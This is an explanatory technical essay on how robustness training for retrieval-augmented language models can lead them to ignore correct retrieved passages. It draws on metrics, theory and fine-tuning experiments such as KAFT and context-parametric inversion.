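# How robustness training can teach language models to ignore correct retrieved passages

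## Retrieved passages, memory and the two ways to misjudge them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a search system and a language model. The search system fetches passages from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model then writes an answer. RAG is popular partly because facts change, and replacing a document in the collection is much easier than retraining a large model, which takes months.

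Search systems also fetch irrelevant or false passages, and models often copy answers from them. Developers therefore train models to resist being misled by these passages. That training can go too far and make models ignore correct passages that contradict what the models learned earlier.

A language model keeps what it learned earlier in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and this store of facts is usually called parametric memory. To find out what the model remembers about a question, researchers ask it the question without a passage and record the reply, called the closed-book answer. In *KnowPO*, a paper on training models to choose between memory and passages, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask for a direct answer without analysis and allow "I don't know". The wording of a closed-book answer does not show whether it is a firmly stored fact or little better than a guess.

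A knowledge conflict occurs when the passage supports an answer different from the closed-book one. Either answer can be right, and Zhang and colleagues point out that both can be wrong.

### Four cases for one question

The running example here comes from Zhang and colleagues. A user asks who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model's closed-book answer is Joe Biden. That was correct until 21 July 2024, when Biden withdrew and Kamala Harris replaced him. One passage in their example reports the withdrawal and names Harris. Another covers only 1968, when President Lyndon Johnson chose not to run again and Hubert Humphrey became the nominee. The running example also includes two invented passages, for a total of four.

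| Case | Date of the question | Passage | What a good reader answers | The error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage agrees with memory | June 2024 | A report that Biden is the presumptive nominee | Biden | None that shows |
| Surprising correct passage | August 2024 | A report that Biden has withdrawn and Harris has replaced him | Harris | Biden |
| Irrelevant passage | June 2024 | The account of 1968 | Biden, from memory | Humphrey |
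| Misleading passage | June 2024 | A false report that Biden has withdrawn and Senator Mark Kelly has replaced him | Biden, from memory | Kelly |

"Irrelevant" has a strict sense in this literature. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) counts a passage as relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question. By this definition the 1968 passage is irrelevant, even though it is about a Democratic president who stood aside and the man who replaced him. It is also a hard case, because it contains the kind of name the question asks for.

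Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, write the ideal as a formula. With $q$ for the question, $c$ for the passage, $a$ for an answer and $a^*$ for the correct one,

$$p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) = \begin{cases} \delta(a - a^*) & \text{if } a^* \in c \\ p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this formula, the model puts all its probability on the correct answer if that answer can be derived from the passage, and otherwise behaves as if it had seen no passage. In the second case, its answer may be false. If the user asks in August and the search system finds only the 1968 passage, the model should fall back on Biden. Zhang and colleagues count Biden as the ideal reply in that situation too, because their standard there is whether the model chose the right source.

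The formula also requires knowing $a^*$, which the model isn't given. The false report about Kelly in June and the true report about Harris in August could match almost word for word, and both contradict the stored answer equally. The model can tell them apart only by clues such as the date, the publisher or a second passage. Selective trust means using such clues to follow the true report and discount the false one.

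Published definitions disagree on this point. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, the Kelly report falls in the second line, so the model should answer from memory. Li and colleagues rank any relevant passage above memory and judge relevance by entailment, not truth, so their ideal model answers Kelly. The right response can also depend on the user. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models under instructions to use only the passages, to prefer the passages, or to prefer memory. Under the first instruction, a model given the 1968 passage should answer "I don't know".

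### Robustness training, overtrust and overcorrection

Each robustness training example contains a question, a set of passages with some flaw in it, and a target answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the target answer more probable given that question and those passages. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) follows earlier work in dividing the flaws into related but unhelpful passages, unrelated passages, and counterfactual passages, which someone has altered to support a different answer. According to the survey of earlier work in *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026), some methods train on the answer alone, while others have the model write out its reasoning from the noisy passages to the answer.

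The target varies between methods. Li and colleagues note that most question-answering datasets pair every passage with the true answer, whether or not the passage contains it. Their method uses the closed-book answer as the target when the passage is irrelevant. For the 1968 passage in August, the target is Harris under the first rule and Biden under the second.

This training is meant to correct overtrust, in which the model adopts an answer from an irrelevant or misleading passage ("Humphrey" or "Kelly" in the example). The opposite error is to answer "Biden" even though the correct Harris report is in the input. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes both as current problems for RAG systems, and Zhang and colleagues call them "contextual overinclusion" and "contextual ignorance".

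Overcorrection is narrower than contextual ignorance. It occurs when training against bad passages makes a model use valid passages less than it did before. A model that already answered Biden before the training has a fault, but the training didn't cause it.

### The passage-following rate

The basic measurement is the share of conflicts in which the model gives the passage's answer:

$$\text{passage-following rate} = \frac{\text{conflicts in which the model gives the passage's answer}}{\text{all conflicts tested}}$$

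The quantity has many names. Li and colleagues call it controllability, and Zhang and colleagues call it adherence, written $R_{Ad}$. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls it context faithfulness, and Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) call it context fidelity in *FIDES*. *KARLA* (2026), which tests models on an altered knowledge base, reports it as accuracy against the counterfactual answer.

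An older measure runs the other way. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, defined a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gives its original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the answer now in the passage. It is nearly the complement of the passage-following rate, except that it leaves out every reply that is neither. Suppose a model follows the passage in 50% of conflicts, keeps its old answer in 20% and says something else in the remaining 30%. Its passage-following rate is 50%, yet $1 - M_R$ comes to 71%.

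Those other replies are common. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama2-7B, averaged over six datasets, updated correctly in 77.0% of conflicts, kept its old answer in 1.6% and changed to a wrong answer in 21.3%. Wrong changes can come from misreading. The Harris report, for example, lists Kelly among the possible running mates, and a model could mistakenly pick his name. A model's passage-following rate may therefore fall because it reads less accurately, even if it doesn't return to its remembered answers more often. Overcorrection becomes the natural explanation only if the share of retained answers also rises.

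Rates from different papers are not directly comparable either, because the papers score answers differently. *KARLA* requires an exact match, Li and colleagues accept an output that contains more than 80% of the answer's words, and Kortukov and colleagues use a trained model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Why ordinary scores hide the loss

When the passage and the model's memory agree, a model that ignores the passage gives the same answer as one that reads it carefully. Overcorrection therefore does damage only when the two conflict, and on many tests they usually agree. On TriviaQA, Kortukov and colleagues found conflicts in 33% of questions for Llama2-7B and only 15% for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B, so a version of Mixtral that ignored every passage could score as high as 85%. On NewsQA, where the questions are about particular news stories, conflicts made up 78%,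 and a model that ignored every passage would fail on most questions.

With $k$ for the share of conflicts, the overall score is

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-k)\,A + k\,F$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the questions without a conflict and $F$ is the passage-following rate, assuming that the passages are correct. If $k$ is 15% and training cuts $F$ from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy drops by three points. A small gain elsewhere, say from tidier answer formats, would cover that. Li and colleagues met an extreme version of this with PaLM 540B, a Google model. They fine-tuned it in two ways and got similar performance on regular passages, but one version was 24 times as good as the other at following passages that contradicted its memory.

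To show overcorrection, a study needs to compare the model before and after training, test it with valid passages, and separately count the cases where a valid passage conflicts with the model's memory.

The comparison matters because models already differ a great deal before robustness training. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, Baichuan2-7B-chat followed only 43.5% of conflicting passages before any of their training. *KARLA* reports that accuracy on altered facts in the prompt falls from 89.1% in the first of its popularity groups to 77.8% in the last, where the model is probably most certain of its own answer. Robustness training did not cause that drop. Without a figure from before training, a low rate afterwards could simply be the rate the model started with.

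A study without valid passages can reward a model for ignoring passages regardless of whether they are correct. Zhang and colleagues measure noise robustness as the share of replies to irrelevant passages that match the closed-book answer, so a model that ignored every passage would score 100%. The robustness figure is usable because they also report adherence.

Studies most easily miss the requirement to count separately the cases where a passage conflicts with the model's memory. Shen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of helpful and distracting passages and found that the models became better at resisting distraction and still performed well with helpful passages. That is good evidence against a general loss of reading ability. But their score for helpful passages pools questions the model could already answer with questions it could not, so the average could hide a loss limited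 to conflicts. One of their five datasets consists of questions about particular Amazon products, which the models knew almost nothing about, so they had to read the passages but seldom had a stored answer to override.

### Counterfactual passages as stand-ins

Testing how a model handles conflicts requires passages that contradict its memory, and most experimenters create these themselves. Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answer is a named entity and replaced every mention of that entity in the passage with another, usually of the same type. In a passage about the First World War, for example, they replaced Germany with Taiwan as the country on which the United States declared war. Li and colleagues used a language model to generate plausible false answers and swapped those in.

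The procedure is automatic and needs few resources. It creates a conflict on facts the model certainly has in memory, and the model's answer shows which source it used. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) adds that invented facts are less likely to have leaked into the training data. Another drawback of real recent facts is that they may be new to one model but already known to a model trained later.

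But the passage is false, so a model that still answers Germany has the history right and gets a lower score for it. Following a false passage is only a proxy for accepting a true one, and there is reason to expect models to treat the two differently, because invented facts clash with everything connected to them. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* gives the example of an edit that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a model trained on the claim that Japan's official language is Swedish recalled the claim, then overrode it with Japanese. That experiment altered the weights and used no retrieved passages, but it shows that a model can reject a statement for being absurd, and such a model might still accept the Harris report.

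Tests with real documents support the same conclusion. Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions that models answered wrongly from memory, then supplied a genuine passage with the correct answer. The three models reported in the main text kept their old answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of conflicts, depending on the model and dataset. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found rates of up to 20% with one training set and 75% with another. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial passages with web evidence for fact-checking. Models rarely moved away from the position of the real evidence, but they often moved away from that of artificial evidence that refuted a claim.

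The difference between the two retention figures overstates the effect of truth alone, because the studies also differ in the models they used and the strength of the memories they tested. Longpre and colleagues tested questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas Kortukov and colleagues tested its mistakes, many of which were probably weak guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that an untrained model changed its closed-book answer less often when that answer was more probable. The example of Biden in August 2024 mixes the two designs, because the answer is wrong but the model's memory of it is strong after it was right for so long.

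Artificial passages can also make models look better than they are. Kortukov and colleagues found that Llama2-7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when that answer also appeared somewhere in the passage. It does in the Harris report, which has to mention Biden to say that he withdrew. Substitution avoids this difficulty because it removes every mention of the old answer.

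*ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, uses passages that were true at their date. Each is an actual Wikipedia revision or, where no article exists, a dated template. Most of the training experiments, however, rely on counterfactual passages, and they use them for different purposes. Li and colleagues train models to follow these passages, while in the noise-robustness work they are one of the flaws that a model should learn to resist.

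## Theory: when training rewards ignoring the passage

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability. If many training passages are wrong, a model can lower its loss by relying on memory more often, and it may continue to do so when the passages are right. This could depend on how often the training passages were wrong, whether the data ever reward using the passage over memory, and which examples have the most influence as training goes on. The argument for each of these possibilities has a step that could fail.

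### Base rates

Let $m$ be the chance that the model's closed-book answer is right, and $r$ the chance that a passage is reliable, meaning it supports the right answer. Assume these two events are independent, and that an unreliable passage always supports a wrong answer different from the closed-book one. Every question then falls into one of four cases.

| Passage | Memory | Probability | Conflict? | Right answer comes from |
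|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Right | $rm$ | No | Both |
| Reliable | Wrong | $r(1-m)$ | Yes | Passage |
| Unreliable | Right | $(1-r)m$ | Yes | Memory |
| Unreliable | Wrong | $(1-r)(1-m)$ | Yes | Neither |

Conflicts make up $1-rm$ of all questions, and within them

$$P(\text{passage right} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{r(1-m)}{1-rm}, \qquad P(\text{memory right} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{m(1-r)}{1-rm}.$$

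The denominators are the same, so the passage is more likely to be right exactly when $r - rm > m - rm$, which simplifies to $r > m$.

In a hypothetical example, a model's memory is right 70% of the time. In use, 90% of the passages it receives are reliable, but the developer made only half of the training passages reliable, to give the model plenty of practice with bad ones.

| With $m = 0.7$ | In use, $r = 0.9$ | In training, $r = 0.5$ |
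|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with a conflict | 37% | 65% |
| Passage right, among conflicts | 73% | 23% |
| Memory right, among conflicts | 19% | 54% |
| Neither right, among conflicts | 8% | 23% |

Keeping the remembered answer is the better policy in training, but a model that kept doing this in use would be right in 19% of conflicts when it could have been right in 73%. Its overall accuracy would be 70%, the same as with no search system, instead of 90%.

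The usual loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so it doesn't teach a strict rule of this kind. A model trained at $r = 0.5$ that can't tell good passages from bad would put 54% probability on the remembered answer in a conflict and 23% on the passage's answer. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, a common setting in tests, it will choose the remembered answer in every such conflict.

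The threshold also depends on the training target. Li and colleagues' rule uses the closed-book answer as the target when a passage is irrelevant. If a developer applied this rule to every unreliable passage, the passage's answer would be the more frequent target in conflicts only when $r(1-m) > 1-r$, or $r > 1/(2-m)$. With $m = 0.7$, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.77.

The $r > m$ threshold holds even if errors in memory and search aren't independent, and they may not be, since a very recent event is hard for both. Cases where both are right count equally for each, so leaving them out never changes which is right more often. Dependence would change only the percentages. The weak step is using a single $r$ for every passage.

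### Cues that separate good passages from bad

A model that can recognize cues to reliability has no reason to treat all passages alike. Suppose that half the training passages have a date, and that 80% of the dated passages are reliable but only 20% of the undated ones are. Average reliability is still 0.5, but with $m = 0.7$ the best policy is to follow dated passages and ignore the others. A model that learned this policy would keep following dated passages after training. Base rates can therefore cause overcorrection only if the cues are weak, the model fails to use them, or the cues in training differ from those the model encounters in use.

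Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyzed a simplified model with this kind of choice built in. One predictor, $g$, uses only what the weights store about the query $x$. Another, $h$, uses only the labeled examples in the input. A gate $\alpha$ mixes them separately for each complete input $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + (1-\alpha(\tilde{x}))\,h(\tilde{x})$$

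For each input, the ideal gate compares $r$ and $m$ and uses the predictor with the lower expected error. Bad context in one input therefore doesn't reduce the gate's use of good context in another.

The same analysis explains how a model can come to use its context less as training continues. Irrelevant labels in the input keep the error of $h$ above a minimum. With two possible labels and eight examples, one of them irrelevant, the bound in Chan and colleagues' paper is a loss of about 0.02 under the settings they use for illustration. The error of $g$ keeps falling as the same query recurs in training, and it ends up below that minimum if the query's label is nearly always the same. The gate should then switch to memory. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google model, to memorize certain data, its ability to learn from its input declined. Labeled examples are simpler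 than retrieved passages, so the theory is only an analogy for RAG.

The evidence on whether language models use such cues is mixed. One useful cue is how certain the model's memory is, because a passage that contradicts a dependable memory needs to be more reliable to be worth following. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models hardly used this cue when given a single passage. They followed the passage in 96.7% to 100% of cases where their memory was least certain, and in 94.0% to 98.7% where it was most certain. But rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

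Training can make style a stronger cue. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further on example requests and responses. They tested the models on false claims, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Some prompts made the claim in one bare sentence, and others surrounded it with fluent detail about his being drafted into the NBA.

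| Passage-following rate | Base, one sentence | Tuned, one sentence | Base, fluent passage | Tuned, fluent passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

After tuning, the models were much less likely to accept bare assertions but almost as likely as before to accept fluent passages. This supports the reply to the base-rate argument, since training did not teach the models to reject all passages alike. But the fluent passages were just as false as the bare assertions. A model that relies on style could reject a true one-line news alert that Harris has replaced Biden and accept a well-written fake.

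### When reading and remembering earn the same loss

Training on correct passages can also fail to teach a model to read them. Suppose a training set contains the question about the Democratic candidate once, with the report that Biden is the presumptive nominee and the target "Biden". Reading the passage and remembering the answer both lead to "Biden", just as they lead to the same answer on a test without conflicts. Both can therefore result in the same loss, and nothing in the example favors reading.

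Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, state the point as a theorem. Their paper is about distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Take a training set of questions $q_i$, documents $D_i$ and answers $a_i$, where each question occurs with only one document and that document supports the answer. Their Proposition 1 holds that if a policy $f(q, D)$ that responds to documents is correct on this set, then a policy $g(q)$ that uses only the question makes identical predictions there and has the same loss. The proof builds $g$ by copying:

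$$p_g(\cdot \mid q_i) = p_f(\cdot \mid q_i, D_i)$$

Each question has only one document, so there is only one distribution to copy. The policies differ when someone replaces $D_i$ with a document that supports another answer, because $f$ can then change its reply and $g$ can't.

The condition that each question has only one document matters because a second document could require a different answer. If the training set also paired the same question with the Harris report and the target "Harris", a policy that ignored documents would have to give two answers to the same input. Xu and colleagues prove that its average loss on such a pair is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, which it reaches by splitting its probability evenly between the two answers. If it always gives one answer, it is right at most half the time.

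Adding more passages doesn't remove the problem if the target stays the same. A robustness training set might pair the June question with the true report about Biden, the irrelevant account of 1968 and the false report about Kelly, with "Biden" as the target each time. A policy that ignores passages still fits all three examples perfectly. A policy that reads and believes them gets the Kelly example wrong, so training now penalizes it. Proposition 1 doesn't cover this case because it assumes supporting documents, but the same construction of $g$ works.

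The theorem covers only the training questions, so $g$ can be a lookup table that is useless on any others. It also doesn't require $g$ to match what the model remembers at the start. If the model's closed-book answer to a new question is wrong, it can at first lower its loss only by reading the passage. Answering from memory works as well only after the model has memorized the target. The two strategies are therefore equal from the start only on questions the model can already answer correctly from memory.

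More importantly, equal loss doesn't explain why a model that already reads the passage well would stop doing so. A simple mathematical model in Xu and colleagues' appendix shows how language models with the same training loss can respond differently when the document changes. Let $u$ be the strength of the language model's own preference for the original answer and $v$ the strength of the document's influence. The probability of the original answer is $\sigma(u+v)$ with the original document and $\sigma(u-v)$ with a document that supports the alternative, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on the original document alone depends only on the sum $u+v$. If the sum is 4, the language model gives the original answer a probability of 98% in training, whatever the individual values of $u$ and $v$. When the document changes to support the alternative, a model with $u=1$ and $v=3$ gives the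 original answer a probability of 12%, and one with $u=3$ and $v=1$ gives it 88%.

The tie can cause overcorrection only if something in training moves weight from $v$ to $u$. Misleading passages could do this, because training on them penalizes the document's influence. Xu and colleagues observed a shift towards retained answers in their distillation experiments too, so misleading passages may not be necessary.

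### Context-parametric inversion

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) suggest how instruction tuning on ordinary examples with accurate contexts could produce this shift. They tuned three models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three general instruction datasets and measured, every 50 training steps, how often each model followed a context that contradicted its memory. The tests included biographies with the wrong names, fictional accounts of world events, and requests to end a famous quotation with an unusual word.

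Context use first rose and then fell, a pattern called context-parametric inversion. As Llama2-7B was tuned on the TULU dataset, its context use rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the fictional world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining gradually. Average scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving long after the decline began. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

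Goyal and colleagues then tested possible causes, mostly by tuning Llama2-7B on the Alpaca dataset:

- They removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested the model on capitals. Context use still fell, so the model was not just memorizing facts that the test contradicted.
- They kept only the examples that came with a context, around 30% of the dataset. It still fell, so a shortage of such examples was not a sufficient explanation.
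- They tuned the model on SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word, and it fell there too.
- They removed the 25% of examples whose targets were easiest to predict without the context. Context use then barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD.

They conclude that the harm comes from examples whose context repeats what the model already knows. On these examples, reading the answer from the context and recalling it from memory give equal loss from the start.

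The theory uses a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each input token gets. An input has three tokens, such as Bangkok (the context), Thailand (the subject) and "capital" (the relation), and the target is the context token. In some examples, called context-critical, only the context predicts the answer. In the others, the model already associates the answer more strongly with the subject than with the context.

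With the attention on the relation token at zero, the push that an example gives towards attending to the context is proportional to

$$\sigma_c\,\sigma_s\,(1-p)\,(\ell_c - \ell_s).$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ are the attention on the context and the subject, $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $\ell_c$ and $\ell_s$ are the scores that the context and the subject contribute to that answer. The last bracket is positive for context-critical examples and negative for the rest.

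At the start, the model does badly on the context-critical examples, so $1-p$ is large and these examples have the most influence on training. They shift attention to the context, which lets the model solve them. Their influence then shrinks because $p$ approaches 1 and little attention remains on the subject to move. On the other examples, the shift has weakened the model's best predictor and lowered $p$, so these examples now have the most influence and move attention back to the subject. Training on pure recall examples, which have no context, also increases attention to the subject. So does letting training change what the model associates with each subject, because the model then memorizes the answers to context-critical examples and needs their contexts less.

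The proof covers only a small transformer and its first two updates. It shows that some learning rate (the size of each update) produces the reversal, but not that the usual ones do. It also assumes that at least half of the examples are context-critical and that the model's stored associations stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues found that attention to the context in Llama2-7B rose and then fell, but they make no causal claim about this pattern in deep networks.

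Attention does affect whether larger models follow the passage. Pandere and colleagues cut passage-following in base models by 31 to 83 percentage points by suppressing only the five attention heads that did most to favor the context. They also found that largely the same heads were active before and after instruction tuning, but that tuning changed how strongly those heads acted. This fits a shift in attention, although it doesn't show that redundant examples caused the shift.

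The results of one attempted remedy only partly support the theory. Adding counterfactual examples, in which the subject predicts the wrong answer, should discourage the model from relying on the subject. Goyal and colleagues added enough of these examples to equal 10% of Alpaca, and the model followed the altered biographies more often. But it did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. If a single balance between context and memory controlled all these tasks, the model should have improved on the quotations too.

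Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found a related loss in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. When the input used the chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking, instruction-tuned models were less able to extract and understand information that a user supplied. The 2024 version of the paper reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on such information, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's words less weight. The rarity of these examples can't fully explain inversion, because context use also fell when every training example had a context. Both effects could still operate in ordinary instruction tuning.

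Inversion is a fall in context use from a peak during training, which also makes it different from overcorrection. Llama2-7B's 35% was still above its starting point of 30%. The theorem likewise shows that context use is lower after the second update than after the first, but doesn't compare it with the level before training. Pandere and colleagues compared models before and after tuning and did find a large net loss, but mainly for one-sentence claims.

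The theory covers instruction tuning with correct contexts, whereas robustness training adds misleading ones. If the context token supports a wrong answer while the subject predicts the target, the same calculation shows that training pushes the model away from the context from the first update, rather than only after other examples lose their influence. This extension suggests that robustness training could reduce context use sooner than instruction tuning does. The reply about cues also applies here, because the toy transformer has few ways to tell a misleading context from a valid one.

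### Results that would count against each argument

If the base-rate argument is right, models should follow valid passages less often as $r$ falls, starting with questions where the model's memory is most dependable. A researcher could test this by training copies of one model on sets that differ only in $r$, removing any sign of which passages are unreliable, and testing every copy on the same valid passages. Clearly marking the bad passages should largely prevent the loss. If copies trained at $r = 0.9$ and $r = 0.5$ follow valid passages equally often, or if the marker makes no difference, base rates don't explain overcorrection.

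An experiment can't refute Proposition 1, but it could show that the tie between reading and remembering is harmless. One copy of a model would train on questions with a single supported answer, and another on the same questions with pairs of passages that support different answers. If the argument is right, the first copy will follow conflicting passages less often than before training, and the second will keep more of its ability to follow them. More passes over the same questions should widen the gap, because the first copy will memorize more of the answers. If the first copy still follows conflicting passages at least as often as before, a model can keep its ability to read passages through training that never specifically rewards it.

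If inversion is correct, training on mostly valid passages should make saved versions of the model follow conflicting passages more often at first and less often later, while ordinary scores keep improving. Removing the examples that the model can already answer from memory should prevent the decline, but removing the same number at random should not. If the training set contains many misleading passages, the initial rise might never appear. A passage-following rate that settled early and stayed level would count against inversion and fit the base-rate argument better, since on that argument longer training matters only if it changes how often the model's memory is right.

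## Supervised fine-tuning experiments with noisy passages

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues came close to testing the base-rate argument. They fine-tuned copies of T5, a Google language model, on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google. Each question came with one retrieved passage, and the target was the dataset's answer whether or not the passage contained it. One copy trained on the top search result for every question, and each of the others trained on results from a different, lower rank. Lower results contain the answer less often, so moving down the ranking reduces $r$, the share of reliable passages.

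Longpre and colleagues then tested the copies on passages with substituted answers. Copies whose training passages had contained the answer less often kept their original answer more often. This held for two search systems, one based on matching words and one on learned similarity of meaning. Training on passages known to contain the answer reduced reliance on memory, but the researchers considered such passages too expensive to collect.

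The experiment compares trained copies of T5 with each other, not with T5 before training. It therefore shows that noisy training leaves a model less responsive to passages than clean training does, but not that it causes overcorrection.

Much of the "memory" in this experiment also came from the fine-tuning. A model trained on top results had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on its own training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. When a passage lacks the answer, the model can reliably lower its loss only by memorizing the target, which would explain this difference. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50%, and in the largest models it also rose on unfamiliar ones.

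As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added training examples with substituted answers, equal in number to a quarter of the original set. The memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on those questions but rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on unfamiliar questions. The added examples reward the model for giving whatever answer the passage states, so they could make it rely too heavily on passages. The tests couldn't detect that because every test passage contained either the original answer or its substitute.

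### Noisy fine-tuning and KAFT

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the same models. They wanted a model to rank its sources in a fixed order, with relevant passages first, then its own memory, then irrelevant passages. If $M$ is the model before training, $M'$ the model after it, $q$ the question and $c$ the passage, the targets are

$$M'(c+q) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ is relevant} \\ M(q) & \text{if } c \text{ is irrelevant} \end{cases}$$

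where $a$ is the answer that the passage supports, true or not. They call the method knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. Its main rival in their experiments is noisy fine-tuning, which always uses the true answer as the target. The running example shows the difference, with all questions dated August 2024 and Biden as the closed-book answer.

| Training passage | KAFT target | Noisy fine-tuning target |
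|---|---|---|
| True report about Harris | Harris (from context) | Harris |
| Account of 1968 | Biden (irrelevant context) | Harris |
| No passage | Biden (empty context) | Harris |
| Counterfactual report about Kelly | Kelly (from context) | Example left out |

The words in brackets are part of the KAFT target, so the model has to answer the question and state whether the passage was relevant, although the input has no labels showing which passages are relevant.

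Li and colleagues drew their training data from four public datasets and sorted the passages by relevance. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with retrieved passages, was the hardest to sort because many of its passages contain the answer's words without implying the answer. The researchers filtered these passages by word overlap with the question and with a second model that classifies entailment. One of their counterfactual passages says that Warsaw Pact officials met in Russia to dissolve the alliance, although the meeting was in Hungary.

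The fine-tuning experiments used two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM. To measure passage-following, they used counterfactual passages on questions that all five models had answered correctly from memory, where a model should be least likely to change its answer. To measure robustness, they used questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the passage. An answer passed if fewer than half of its words appeared in the passage. This test detects copying but doesn't check whether the answer is right.

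KAFT was the only fine-tuning method that consistently made models follow counterfactual passages more than they did before fine-tuning. Noisy fine-tuning may still have made some models follow these passages more and others less, so this result is not evidence of a decline in every model.

Noisy fine-tuning also made the models much worse at ignoring irrelevant passages than they were before training, even though its training set had as many of these passages as KAFT's. This is hard to explain if training only raises or lowers a model's trust in passages, because a model with less trust should copy less. A likely explanation is that the models' memories are stronger on the passage-following test, which uses well-known facts, than on the unanswerable questions, many of which are obscure. A model that uses memory when it has a firm answer and copies from the passage when it doesn't would do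 badly on both tests.

Two of Li and colleagues' sample answers fit this explanation, but they do not show an effect of training, because T5 XXL made the same mistakes without noisy fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning, the model named Pink Floyd as Roger Waters's band, although the passage had been altered to say the Rolling Stones. Asked how British art survived in Normandy, it copied "stonework or metalwork" from a passage about Norman art in Britain.

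### What happens as the noise is removed

The most useful result on overcorrection comes from training sets with different amounts of context noise, which is Li and colleagues' term for examples whose target isn't implied by the passage or ignores an answer that the passage implies. None of the sets below contains counterfactual passages. The percentages show how often models followed the passage on counterfactual TriviaQA questions.

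| Training set | Change from the row above | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, loose filter | Closed-book target when the passage lacks the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, strict filter | Closed-book target also when the passage has the words but doesn't imply the answer | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT without TriviaQA | The noisiest dataset removed | 52% | 69% |

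The last step removes noise, but it also leaves out TriviaQA, the source of the test questions, so the model no longer practices on the same kind of question. Longpre and colleagues found that models keep their remembered answers more often on questions that resemble their training data, which could account for part of the final jump. Without that step, the rate still rises by 18 points for PaLM and 17 for T5, about half of the total increase in each case.

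The change of target in the second row affected fewer examples than one might expect, because KAFT and noisy fine-tuning have the same target when the closed-book answer is correct. According to the sampling weights in Li and colleagues' appendix, such cases made up at least two-thirds of the examples with an irrelevant passage or none. The harm therefore probably came from questions whose answer the model did not know and the passage did not supply. Li and colleagues give the same explanation, saying that training on these questions rewards an answer with no link to the passage. The bracketed relevance labels may also have helped KAFT, since the noisy model's sample outputs have none.

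Closed-book targets left the models less reliant on memory than true answers did, contrary to the simplest version of the base-rate argument. The models could presumably recognize many irrelevant passages, and KAFT gave them a consistent rule for each kind of passage.

Most of the full KAFT method's gain in passage-following came from the counterfactual passages it adds, although they made up only around 5% of the training mix by the appendix weights. In tests on T5 XXL, Li and colleagues reduced the counterfactual and irrelevant passages in turn. With fewer counterfactual passages, the model followed passages less, and with fewer irrelevant ones, it was worse at resisting distraction. Each type mainly affected its own measure, although adding counterfactual passages slightly reduced robustness. PaLM 540B was 6 times as robust after KAFT as after noisy fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as robust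 as it was without fine-tuning.

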